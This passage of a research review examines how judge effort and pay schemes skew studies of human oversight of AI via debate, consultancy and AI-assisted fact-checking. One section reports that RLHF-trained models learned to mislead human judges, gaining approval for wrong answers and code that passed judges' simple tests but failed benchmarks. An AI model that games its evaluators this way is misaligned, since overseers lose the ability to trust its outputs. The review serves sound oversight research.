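| Position | Right, 60% rule | Wrong, 60% rule | Right, 75% rule | Wrong, 75% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully confident | +60 | −60 | +45 | −55 |
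| Moderately confident | +45 | −30 | +40 | −33 |
| Slightly confident | +30 | −5 | +35 | −17 |
| Abstain | +15 | +15 | +20 | +20 |

For a slightly confident answer, the formula gives a true break-even point of (15 + 5) / (30 + 5), or 57%, under the 60% rule and (20 + 17) / (35 + 17), or 71%, under the 75% rule. Both are a little lower than the researchers' round figures.

The judges' final answers, after any counter-arguments, came out as follows:

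| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when they answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% rule, no arguments | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| 60% rule, arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| 75% rule, no arguments | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| 75% rule, arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

Judges abstained far more often under the 75% rule than under the 60% rule. On their first judgments, the abstention rate rose from 6.8% to 26.1% with arguments and from 8.0% to 23.0% without them. The arguments didn't make judges more accurate under either rule. Under the 60% rule, judges were slightly less accurate with arguments, though the difference could be due to chance, and under the 75% rule there was no difference. The change of rule had no statistically significant effect on accuracy when the researchers excluded abstentions.

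The extra abstentions replaced right answers as well as wrong ones. Among judges who saw arguments, the share of wrong final answers fell by 7.4 percentage points and the share of right ones by 7.5. If the questions were equally hard in both rounds, about half of the answers that these judges now withheld would have been right. Among judges who saw no arguments, about two-thirds would have been right. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

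Money may not have been the main reason for the change. In a survey after the trial, several judges said they avoided abstaining because they disliked seeming indecisive or thought their job was to pick an answer. When the researchers raised the threshold, they also told judges that knowing when to abstain was a key part of the task and that they would not be disqualified for abstaining often. The experiment can't separate the effect of this message from that of the new bonuses.

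A high threshold also weakens the reward for reading. Over 200 questions, a judge who always abstained without reading would earn $40 under the 75% rule. A judge who read everything, was right 75% of the time and felt equally sure of every answer would earn at most $44, or 2 cents more per question. Under the 60% rule, the same two judges would earn $30 and $60, a difference of 15 cents per question. A judge who can tell which of her answers are more likely to be right would gain more from reading than this. The abstention rates show that these hand-picked judges were not simply collecting money for abstaining, but some participants on a less selective, open platform might do so.

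### Questions with no agreed answer

All of these rules need an answer key, so they can't be used in a persuasion study that asks whether a town should charge cars to enter the centre, or in an oversight study of a question on which experts disagree. The researcher could pay participants for agreeing with the majority, but that would give participants a reason to report what they expect others to say.

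The *Bayesian truth serum* is meant to avoid this. Each participant gives her own answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. She earns more for accurate predictions, and also earns more if her own answer is more common than participants predicted. If people expect 30% of the group to support the charge and 40% do, those who support it earn more. The method relies on people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their view.

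*Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) used this method for questions that participants answered on a six-point scale. To make the predictions easier, the researchers asked participants to predict only what share of people would choose "similar" rather than "different". Studies that use the method often promise bonuses for the most "truthful" answers without explaining the mathematics, so participants have to trust that answering honestly will earn them more.

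Chen and colleagues doubt that the method would work on difficult questions that need detailed analysis. Even where it works, it rewards honesty more than effort. A participant who skims a persuasive chat and truthfully reports that her opinion hasn't changed has done what she is paid to do.

A researcher can still pay for correct answers about the chat, such as which reasons the AI gave for the charge. This gives participants a reason to read it. But someone who studies a chat for a quiz may remember its arguments better than an ordinary user would, so the researcher may measure more persuasion than the chat would produce outside the experiment.

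## When low effort makes human judges look weaker

Suppose 100 people judge a debate about why the lighthouse keeper left his island. Eighty of them weigh the arguments, and 64 of those (80%) are right. The other 20 guess, and about 10 are right. The researcher records an accuracy of about 74% and may conclude that people are worse at judging debates than they really are.

In general:

observed accuracy = (1 − *s*)*a* + *sg*

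The *low-effort share*, *s*, is the fraction of judgments made without real effort. As before, *a* is the accuracy of judges who try and *g* is the accuracy of guessers. Low effort lowers the score by *s*(*a* − *g*), which in this example is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percentage points.

Low effort doesn't always make judges look weaker. If a question is so hard that careful judges do no better than chance, guessing doesn't lower average accuracy. If a misleading argument fools most people who read it, guessing can raise the average. For example, if careful judges pick the right one of two answers only 40% of the time and a fifth of the judges guess at random, average accuracy is 42%.

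Judges who skip the debate may keep their first answer rather than guess at random, so they don't always score 50%. If first answers are right only 40% of the time, these judges lower the final score more than judges who flip a coin.

Guessing also shrinks the measured difference between two methods. Suppose judges who try score 80% with debate and 70% with consultancy. If 20% of the judges in each group guess, the researcher observes 74% and 66%, a difference of 8 points instead of 10. If debates are more tedious to read, and 40% of judges guess with debate but only 10% with consultancy, both groups score 68% and debate appears to have no advantage.

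### One score, several explanations

A researcher who observes 60% accuracy on two-option questions has one number and wants to know two things: how many judges guessed, and how good the others were. Perhaps nobody guessed and everyone is right 60% of the time. Perhaps half guessed and the rest are right 70% of the time, or two-thirds guessed and the rest are right 80% of the time. The score is the same in all three cases, but other measurements would differ:

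| | Nobody guesses | Half guess | Two-thirds guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of judges who try | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Observed accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Observed accuracy on very easy questions | 100% | 75% | 67% |
| Same answer when asked again | 100% | 75% | 67% |
| Observed accuracy if higher pay halves the guessing | 60% | 65% | 70% |

The table assumes that judges who try get every easy question right and give the same answer whenever a question is repeated. It also assumes that judges who start trying because of the pay do as well as those who were already trying.

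Easy questions are the simplest of these tests. About half of guesses are right, so each wrong answer to an easy question suggests about two guesses. In the first debate study by Parrish and colleagues, for example, the median worker got 88.9% of the catch trials right, which suggests that the worker guessed on about 22% of them, or fewer if some errors were slips. But a judge may answer an easy question at a glance and still guess on the hard ones, so this method can underestimate guessing on the questions that matter most.

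Repeating a question to check attention works better for short items than for debates, because a debate judge remembers the story and her verdict. An attentive judge who is torn between two answers may also change her mind.

Response times can also help detect guessing. If half the judges are guessing to save time, there should be a cluster of very fast answers that are right about 50% of the time. Fast answers that are right 80% of the time probably come from able judges. This check misses people who guess slowly.

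Randomly varying judges' pay is the most direct test of whether low effort makes them look weaker, since it can change effort while the questions stay the same. But it needs a large sample, and if judges can use a chatbot, a bonus may raise accuracy without making them think harder.

The higher the accuracy, the less guessing there can have been. If 88% of answers are right, at most 24% can be coin flips, because half of the coin flips would be wrong. If 60% are right, up to 80% could be coin flips. The score is therefore hardest to interpret when it is low, which is also when people are most tempted to conclude that the judges lacked ability.

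### What majority voting removes

Researchers can reduce the effect of guessing by giving the same question to many judges and taking the most common answer. Suppose 30 judges consider the lighthouse debate, and 20 of them guess and split roughly evenly. The 10 who tried then decide the result, so the majority is usually right if most of those 10 are right. The guessers won't always split evenly, so the panel has to be fairly large.

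An improvement under majority voting doesn't prove that anyone guessed, because voting also removes honest mistakes if different judges make them on different questions. For example, five careful judges who are each independently right 60% of the time reach 68% accuracy by majority vote.

Voting can't remove a mistake that most attentive judges share. In the fact-checking study *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), Prolific participants were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote, with about five or six ratings per item. Five independent raters with the same individual accuracy would reach about 90% by majority vote, so many of the participants' errors were probably shared, which random clicking would not explain.

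### Four premises behind "people cannot judge this"

When judges score badly, it is tempting to conclude that people can't judge this kind of question. The conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The judges' accuracy was low.
2. They tried.
3. They had enough time, tools and information to find the answer.
4. They resemble the people who would do the judging in practice.

If the judges didn't try, the score partly describes their motivation. If they had too little time, it describes people in a hurry.

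Whether a score is low depends on what it is compared with. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave judges two-option questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. In debates, two people who had the story argued for opposite answers and could quote from it, and the judge decided when to end the debate. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The 84% is good compared with the highest realistic score, which the researchers put at about 92.5% because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong official answer.

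*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used similar questions with AI debaters. Judges scored 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. A judge who read the question but skipped the debate might therefore score about 60%, which would suggest that the debate had not helped.

These results differ from those of Parrish and colleagues, whose judges in 2022 gained nothing from arguments on similar questions. The later debates were longer, the debaters were more skilled or were AI systems, and the judges couldn't look at the story themselves. The 2022 study tested only one way of running debates, so it didn't show that people can't learn from them. Too much changed between the studies to say whether effort played a part.

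### Whether the judges tried

Michael and colleagues used 19 New York University employees as judges, including 12 students from the debate team and 6 members of the research team. The judges earned an hourly wage whatever their score, so they gained nothing by rushing, and a leaderboard ranked them by how much confidence they placed in the right answer. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through Pareto, a platform that finds workers by referral, and kept 21 based on how often they agreed with the others and how well they explained their answers. Each of these judges had four weeks to answer 47 questions.

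Both teams reviewed the wrong verdicts and recorded the likely causes. Michael and colleagues attributed 38% of the wrong debate verdicts and 20% of the wrong consultancy verdicts partly to inattention, meaning that the judge missed a clear argument for the right answer. Khan and colleagues' figures were 25% for debate and 11% for consultancy.

These percentages sound large, but they are shares of a small number of errors. In the first study, 38% comes to about 9 of 154 debates. Inattentive judges must also have been right sometimes. If each inattentive verdict was in effect a coin flip, the model gives these estimates:

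| | Observed accuracy | Estimated low-effort share | Estimated accuracy of judges who tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, debate | 84% | 12% | 89% |
| Michael and colleagues, consultancy | 74% | 10% | 77% |
| Khan and colleagues, debate | 88% | 6% | 90% |
| Khan and colleagues, consultancy | 78% | 5% | 79% |

By this estimate, inattention lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points and made debate look slightly less useful than it was. The estimate is rough because a judge who misses one argument isn't necessarily guessing at random, many wrong verdicts had several causes, and an argument can seem clearer to a researcher who already knows the answer.

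Stopping early was another sign of limited effort. Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the debates judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. The leaderboard score included a small penalty for each extra round, but raising the judge's confidence in the right answer from 80% to 83% would have offset it. The researchers suggest requiring another round or rewarding correct answers more.

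Ordinary crowdsourcing participants may try less hard. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used 68 Prolific judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, chosen from a pool of 650 candidates. Each session took about 11 minutes. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

How often these judges changed their answers limits how many could have been answering at random. After a debate, judges with mainstream views switched away from a right answer about 13% of the time and from a wrong one about 43% of the time. Someone answering at random would switch half the time in both cases. So at most about 27% of the judges who started with the right answer could have chosen their final answer at random, and the share would be that high only if no attentive judge was misled. This limit doesn't cover judges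 who ignored the debate and kept their first answer.

In the same study, an AI judge told to adopt a participant's background and beliefs scored 78.5% on the debates, about 8 points more than the human judges. Guessing alone could explain this difference if nearly 30% of the human verdicts were coin flips. That is unlikely, because it is close to the limit for judges with mainstream views. The AI's instructions may matter more, since AI judges without a persona scored 69.8%, about the same as people.

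### Judges misled by a trained model

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, makes wrong answers harder to catch. Judges checked work from language models before and after this training, without knowing which version had produced it.

For reading questions, the researchers hired 45 freelancers on Upwork and gave each of them ten practice judgments. They dropped ten people, mostly for very low accuracy or for agreeing with whatever the model wrote. The remaining 35 saw a passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice and argument for it. They had three minutes for each judgment and earned $3 if they were right and $1.50 if they were wrong.

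For programming questions, the researchers started with 20 students and kept 10 after removing those who were very careless or whose answers looked like ChatGPT's. These judges had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run it on test cases they wrote themselves. A right answer given with full confidence earned $9, and a wrong one earned $1.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways. One used past human verdicts on the same kind of argument, and the other used general ratings of chatbot answers.

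| | Wrong judgments, before → after training | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on similar verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, trained on general ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models themselves hardly became more accurate. They became better at getting approval.

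Random guessing is a poor explanation for these results. Guessing alone could have lowered the programming judges' accuracy from 68.7% to 54.3% only if about 77% of their judgments of the trained model were random guesses, even assuming nobody had guessed before. In one of the reading tests, judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance, so more guessing would have improved their score.

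A judge can also save effort by accepting anything that looks convincing. For this to raise the acceptance of wrong answers from 41.0% to 65.1%, judges would have had to approve about 41% of the trained model's wrong answers without checking them, and apply their usual standards to the rest. That is possible, since a polished argument may persuade people to stop checking.

Wen and colleagues looked for such a drop in effort and didn't find one. The reading judges used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, but this is weak evidence because the time limit would hide any difference. There is better evidence from the programming judges, who spent 558 seconds on each of the trained model's programs, compared with 540 on each of the earlier model's, and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's. Nine of the ten still made more errors when judging the trained model.

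The scoring makes the reading result harder to interpret. Judges could answer "unsure", and the researchers counted this as rejecting the model's answer, so a judge who gave up when the model was wrong was scored as having caught the error. Part of the rise in accepted wrong answers may come from judges who moved from "unsure" to mildly persuaded, which is less alarming than judges abandoning a correct belief.

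### Time, tools and missing evidence

The reading passages in that study averaged about 5,000 tokens, or just under 4,000 words. Reading one at 250 words a minute would take about 15 minutes, but judges had only three. Their errors therefore show how well people check an answer when they can only skim the source. Wen and colleagues reply that people who rate chatbots often spend only about a minute, so three minutes may be generous by comparison. That supports a conclusion about quick ratings, but not about how well people could judge if they had several hours.

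The programming judges had better tools, but in a pilot they wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests for each program, compared with about 34 in the benchmark the problems came from. The researchers then rewarded the model for passing the two simplest benchmark tests, to imitate how people check code. One program written by the trained model passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

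*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes between how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. More careful judges would make fewer mistakes when running a test. But if a faulty program can pass two simple tests, running them more carefully won't reveal the fault, so the judge needs better tests, and perhaps training in how to write them.

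In debate studies, judges also depend on what the debaters show them. In the study by Khan and colleagues, the debater with the right answer chose poor quotations in 67% of the debates that judges got wrong. Michael and colleagues found that the honest debater used evidence poorly in 46% of the debates their judges got wrong. A judge can read every word of a debate and still get the answer wrong if neither debater quotes the decisive sentence.

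Consultancy makes this problem worse because nobody has a reason to reveal what the adviser leaves out. Failure to get key evidence from a dishonest adviser contributed to 74% of judges' errors in consultancy in Khan et al. and 52% in Michael et al.

Khan and colleagues also found that combining several judges' verdicts on a question, with more weight on the confident ones, raised debate accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. The other judges may have made up for one judge's lapse, or another judge may have seen better arguments for the right answer. The researchers leave open which explanation is correct.

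### Strong judges and ordinary ones

Motivated people still fail when they lack the knowledge or evidence they need. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human advisers who argued for a wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time, even though the judges had no financial reason to hurry and could keep asking questions. Judges did worse in consultancies than in debates despite working longer, with an average of four rounds compared with 2.7.

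Recchia and colleagues raise a related doubt about an encouraging 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. They reanalysed the data and found that participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. They suspect that people gave their own answer when they already knew it and otherwise copied the chatbot. Longer conversations about harder questions may also explain the pattern. But if their explanation is right, the good results depended partly on what participants already knew, an advantage that shrinks as AI systems learn more.

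Extra research doesn't necessarily help either. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants searched online for evidence about an AI system's answers and became more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong.

The models in these studies were also weak by current standards. Wen and colleagues used two 7-billion-parameter models, which were small even in 2024. A more capable system might mislead a careful judge more often, and effort would then protect her less.

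Choosing strong judges can have the opposite effect and make human oversight look better than it would be in practice. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the top half of the judges were right in at least 90% of human debates, and the best two were right in all 36 they judged between them. Some of this is luck, because picking out the highest scorers afterwards also selects for luck. But even if the skill is real, a company that needs millions of ratings can't hire only competitive debaters.

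Screening also fails to separate effort from ability. When Wen and colleagues dropped judges with low accuracy, they removed people who tried and couldn't do the task along with people who weren't trying. Khan and colleagues screened for agreement and good explanations instead of correct answers, which works even when nobody knows the truth. But it could still remove a judge who disagreed with the others because she was right.

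Researchers should choose judges according to what they want to know. To find out whether anyone can oversee a system by judging debates, they should recruit able people, pay them well and give them plenty of time. To predict the quality of ratings from a crowdsourcing platform, they should use its ordinary participants under its usual conditions, even if some are careless.

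## When low effort makes AI assistance look stronger

A judge who isn't trying has to guess when she works alone, but with an AI helper she can copy its answer. In the tenancy example, a participant who skips the agreement has a 50% chance of being right about the deposit. If she copies a helper that is right 85% of the time, she will also be right 85% of the time. The researcher sees a 35-point improvement and may conclude that the helper improved her judgement.

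### Copying instead of guessing

Suppose that the same share of judgments, *s*, involves no effort in both groups, and that low-effort judges guess when alone and copy when they have help. Then:

measured assistance effect = (1 − *s*)(*a*₁ − *a*₀) + *s*(*q* − *g*)

For judges who try, *a*₀ is their accuracy without help and *a*₁ is their accuracy with it. The AI's accuracy is *q*, and a guesser's is *g*. The first part of the formula is the benefit to judges who try, and the second comes from copying.

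If 30% of judges make no effort, the AI is right 85% of the time, and its help is useless to the judges who try, the measured effect is 0.3 × (85 − 50), or 10.5 percentage points, all of it from the judges who make no effort.

The size of this error depends on how often the AI is right on the questions in the study. The table keeps the low-effort share at 30%:

| AI accuracy | Measured effect if the real benefit is 0 | Measured effect if the real benefit is 10 points |
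|---|---|---|
| 85% | 10.5 points | 17.5 points |
| 60% | 3.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 50% | 0.0 points | 7.0 points |
| 30% | −6.0 points | 1.0 point |

When the AI is right half the time, copying is no better than guessing, so low effort only makes any real benefit look smaller. When researchers choose questions because the AI gets them wrong, copying makes useful help look nearly worthless and useless help look harmful. In general, low effort exaggerates the benefit of assistance only if *q* − *g* is larger than the real benefit.

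The share of low-effort judges may also differ between the groups, because seeing an answer can tempt people to copy it when they would otherwise have tried. Suppose that careful judges are right 70% of the time with or without help. Without help, 10% of judges guess and are right half the time, so the group scores 68%. With a helper that is right 85% of the time, half of the judges copy its answer and the rest judge carefully, so the group scores 77.5%. Accuracy rises by 9.5 points even though the share of judgments made with careful thought falls from 90% to 50%.

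Researchers can look for copying by separating the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. With a low-effort share of 30%, copying raises accuracy by 15 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 15 points when the AI is wrong. Average accuracy hides the loss if the AI is usually right. But this pattern doesn't prove that anyone was lazy, because *over-reliance* (accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong) also occurs when a judge checks the answer carefully and is fooled.

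A bonus for correct answers might separate the two explanations, since it should reduce copying that comes from low effort. But a good helper also weakens the incentive to try. A judge working alone who tries instead of guessing gains an average of *b* × (*a* − *g*) per question, where *b* is the bonus, *a* is her accuracy when she tries and *g* is her accuracy when she guesses. If she has a helper with accuracy *q*, she can copy its answers, so trying gains her only *b* × (*a* − *q*). With a 40-cent bonus, a judge who would guess correctly 50% of the time and can reach 70% alone earns an extra 8 cents per question by trying. If her helper is right 85% of the time and she can reach 90% by checking its answers, checking earns her an extra 2 cents. If checking leaves her below 85%, she earns more by copying.

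### Help that replaces a judge's own work

Some AI helpers don't give an answer that participants can copy. For example, a helper for fact-checkers might only show a few quotations from relevant web pages. A judge who would never have searched for these quotations can still glance at them and often choose correctly. She is using evidence, so her improvement doesn't come only from deferring to the AI, but the helper did searching that she could have done herself.

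For example, suppose 60% of fact-checkers search properly and are right 75% of the time with or without the quotations. The other 40% don't search, and are right 55% of the time alone and 70% of the time with the quotations. The quotations then raise the group's accuracy from 67% to 73%. If better pay halves the share who don't search, the quotations raise accuracy from 71% to 74%, so their benefit falls from 6 points to 3 even though the quotations are the same.

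Other kinds of help take effort to use. A judge who isn't trying will probably skip a long debate or a page of search results and guess, as she would have alone. This makes the help look weaker than it is.

| What the helper shows | What a low-effort judge is likely to do | Effect on the measured benefit |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | Copy it | Usually too large if the AI is mostly right, too small if it is mostly wrong |
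| A few short quotations | Glance at them | Larger than it would be for motivated judges |
| A long debate or many search results | Skip them | Too small |

### The DeepMind fact-checking experiments

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested all of these kinds of help. Participants recruited through Prolific checked the accuracy of single sentences written by Google's chatbot, and could search the web. An AI fact-checker researched the same sentences and gave each verdict a confidence score. The researchers planned to use the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and leave the other sentences to people, so their main analysis covers the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these.

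The researchers compared ten separate groups, with an average of 72 people in each. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. Participants earned an hourly wage, and the instructions told them to value quality over quantity, so they had less reason to hurry than people on a flat fee. Four of the groups scored as follows:

| What participants saw | Overall accuracy | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
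|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Opposing AI arguments | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

The 45% is not in the paper but follows from the other figures in its row.

Participants who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did about 15 points better than the unassisted group when the AI was right and 16 points worse when it was wrong. This is close to what the copying model predicts if 30% of people guess when unassisted and copy the AI when they have help. It would also happen if attentive participants found the AI's reasoning persuasive. Because the AI was wrong so often on these sentences, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The AI was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences in the collection. At that accuracy,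 the same two changes would have produced an average gain of nearly 11 points, which would have made the help look successful.

Only the search results and quotations clearly raised accuracy on the 280 sentences. If they had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2 times in 100 (*p* = .023). Copying is unlikely to explain the improvement, because this help gave participants no verdict to copy. But the quotations could have helped mainly by giving people information they wouldn't have bothered to search for.

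The group that saw opposing arguments had about twice as much text to read as any other group. The researchers suspect that many participants gave up and ignored it. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about how useful the arguments would be to someone who read them.

The scoring may also have favoured assistance slightly. Participants could answer "Can't confidently assess", which the instructions discouraged and the scoring counted as wrong. If the quotations led someone to choose another answer instead, their score could rise even if they were guessing.

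#### Adding a bonus

The researchers repeated three of the conditions with new participants and offered them a bonus equal to an hour's pay if they completed at least six ratings and got 80% right.

| | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| With search results and quotations | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Assistance effect | 6.0 points | 3.5 points |

With the bonus, the assistance effect was no longer statistically significant (*p* = .348), and Jain and colleagues write that the bonus decreased the positive effect of assistance. But the effects with and without the bonus don't clearly differ, so this result doesn't establish that motivated people don't need the help. On the log-odds scale that the researchers used for their tests, the effect was 0.308 without the bonus (standard error 0.136) and 0.130 with it (standard error 0.138). The difference is 0.178, with a standard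 error of about 0.194, so *z* is roughly 0.9. If the bonus didn't change the effect of assistance, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance more than a third of the time.

The timing also weakens the comparison. The unassisted bonus group took part at the same time as the groups without a bonus, but the assisted bonus groups took part a week later. Any change in who was online or how experienced they were would affect the 3.5-point figure.

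If the quotations mainly made up for searches people skipped, the bonus should have raised accuracy mostly among people working alone. Their accuracy rose by 1.6 points, which could easily be chance, but the data also can't rule out a true rise of 4 points, as in the earlier example. The experiment is compatible with the idea that help replaces effort, but provides little support for it.

The bonus also didn't reduce over-reliance. On sentences the AI got wrong, the bonus raised the accuracy of people working alone from about 61% to 67%, a barely statistically significant difference (*p* = .049). But participants who saw the AI's verdict did about as badly on those sentences with the bonus as without it, so if they were copying the AI to save effort, the bonus didn't stop them.

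The bonus may have been too weak. For the reasons given earlier, a target of 80% offers little encouragement to someone who is right two-thirds of the time. Still, participants offered a bonus seemed to spend longer on each sentence, so some of them probably responded to it. The extra time brought no clear improvement, as with the students in Nairobi.

Every form of help also made participants slower on average. This is evidence against the idea that most of them glanced at the verdict and moved on, but a minority may have done so.

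#### More practised participants

Jain and colleagues ran the experiment again with people from the same pool, many of whom had by then done more fact-checking. They were right on 74.1% of the 280 difficult sentences when working alone, up from 67.3%. The search results and quotations no longer made a clear difference. Showing the AI's full output, including its confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

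This fits the idea that people who search well gain little from someone else's search. However, practice improves ability, so the result doesn't show that low effort caused the earlier benefit. Practice also may not have been the only change. Participants in the first experiment completed about 25 ratings an hour, compared with 13 in the last. Three of the four later groups had help, which slows people down, but the later participants may also have been more careful. People who disliked the work had probably stopped coming back.

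### Careful people who still defer to the AI

The experiments by Recchia and colleagues show that people can rely heavily on an AI after working hard on a question. In the first experiment, run on Prolific, participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71% when they used a chatbot whose direct answers were right 75% of the time. Copying alone could explain the whole rise, because participants would also have scored 71% if they had copied the chatbot's direct answer on 80% of the questions and kept their own first answer on the rest.

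The details suggest that participants did more than this. They spent a median of about seven minutes on each question, and the researchers replaced anyone who averaged under two minutes. Participants gave 768 answers. The chatbot's direct answer was wrong in 192 of these cases, and participants still got 72 of them right. To reach 71% overall, they must have rejected the chatbot's correct answer about 100 times. They rejected wrong answers at about twice the rate of right ones, 38% compared with 18%, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But the chatbot was right so often that they lost more by overruling it than they gained.

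Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which participants were right and the chatbot's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the chatbot had supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants had caught it contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. Of the other 12, some involved mistakes in recording the answer or outside knowledge, and the rest had no clear explanation.

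The researchers also tried to encourage people to question the chatbot by having half of them first read an argument for each answer. This group did better than the others when the chatbot's direct answer was wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Overall, the group that read the arguments was right 73% of the time and the others 69%, but the main tests showed no clear benefit.

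#### A bonus that participants could hardly aim for

Half the participants learned that they could earn a £6 bonus on top of about £18 for taking part. The bonus offer had no significant effect on their accuracy or their confidence in the right answer.

The result is weak evidence about incentives because the bonus was so remote. A participant would earn it only if her way of questioning the chatbot raised another AI's accuracy by at least 10 percentage points on 72 new questions. She had no practical way to tell whether she was getting closer to that target, and she would find out whether she had reached it a month or two later. Nobody reached the target, though one participant came within a fraction of a point.

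The other half also had an incentive. Both groups learned that anyone who met the target would join a pool of "super-contributors" whom the researchers hoped to invite to more exclusive studies. The experiment therefore tested only the effect of adding £6 to that incentive. Each group gave only 384 answers, so the experiment would probably have missed a real improvement of 5 points.

#### Paying $15 for each correct answer

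The second experiment by Recchia and colleagues used a more direct bonus. They hired 106 freelancers through Upwork, gave each 48 questions over several weeks, and paid $17.50 a question. For each question, the freelancers saw an AI's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online while recording their screens. Half of them also saw AI-written suggestions about what to look up.

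The 67 freelancers in the first wave received no bonus for correct answers, while the remaining 39, in the second wave, earned an extra $15 for each one. Accuracy without the suggestions was 74% in both waves, and accuracy with them rose from 72% in the first wave to 75% in the second. The researchers also changed the instructions between the waves, so this small rise may be unrelated to the bonus.

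The bonus was large, but it gave the freelancers little reason to do their own research instead of copying the AI's answer. A freelancer who copied every answer would earn an average bonus of $11.25 per question, while one who reached 80% accuracy through research would earn $12. The extra 75 cents for 20 minutes of work comes to $2.25 an hour.

However, the freelancers did do the research, and searching online made them more confident even in wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A freelancer who found that one claim in the AI's explanation was true may have taken this as support for the AI's conclusion. If so, more effort of the same kind would make over-reliance worse.

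Ten other freelancers did the same research without seeing the AI's answers, and were right 73% of the time. The AI's answers therefore appeared to add about 1 percentage point, compared with 16 in the Prolific experiment. The group was small and not randomly assigned, and its scores ranged from 50% to 90%, so the 1-point figure is very uncertain. Still, the contrast shows how much an AI's apparent value depends on what people do without it. The Prolific baseline was participants' own first guesses, while the ten freelancers had 20 minutes and access to the web.

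### Beating the AI without evaluating it

When people working with an AI score higher than the AI does alone, they can't have copied its answer every time. Participants did this in a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, who suggested that cross-examining the chatbot had helped.

A participant can score higher than both the chatbot and her own unaided score without judging any of the chatbot's answers. Suppose she knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, so she is right 55% of the time on her own. Suppose also that the chatbot is right on 65% of the questions she knows and 65% of those she doesn't. If she answers the questions she knows and copies the chatbot on the rest, she will be right 79% of the time.

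In their reanalysis, Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of this strategy. On factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a second set of data from Bowman and colleagues, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination had produced the good results, we might expect right answers to follow longer conversations.

The evidence is suggestive at best, since harder questions may also lead to longer conversations. On the study's questions about long reading passages, people with the chatbot again did better than the chatbot alone, but conversation length had no clear relationship to accuracy. Recchia and colleagues accept that their explanation doesn't cover the reading questions, where people and the chatbot may have had different strengths.

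### A bonus that reduced over-reliance

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance is partly a choice. They suggest that people weigh, perhaps unconsciously, the effort of checking the AI's answer against what they expect to gain from being right.

They tested this by asking Prolific participants which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its suggestion was usually right. In some conditions, the AI's path was also highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so participants could find the error by following it.

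Highlighting the AI's suggested path made its answer easier to check and reduced over-reliance on the AI in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which were hard work to solve alone. It made no clear difference in smaller mazes. Written directions such as "left, up, right", which take much longer to follow, were no better than a suggestion with no explanation. When the researchers made errors visible by turning the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer.

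To test the effect of pay, Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 114 people large mazes. Each participant earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the study and 50 cents in the other, in random order. Participants accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions when they were paid more. Seeing the highlighted path also reduced over-reliance, with an estimated effect more than twice that of higher pay.

This is good evidence that some over-reliance comes from low effort, since the task and the AI stayed the same while the pay changed. It is less clear that a bonus would help in an ordinary study. The experiment had no condition without a bonus, and a payment of 1 cent may have put people off, as very small payments did in Gneezy and Rustichini's experiment. Participants also saw the rate change halfway through, and Yin and colleagues found that people respond more to such changes than to the size of the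 bonus.

### Why the bonus experiments disagree

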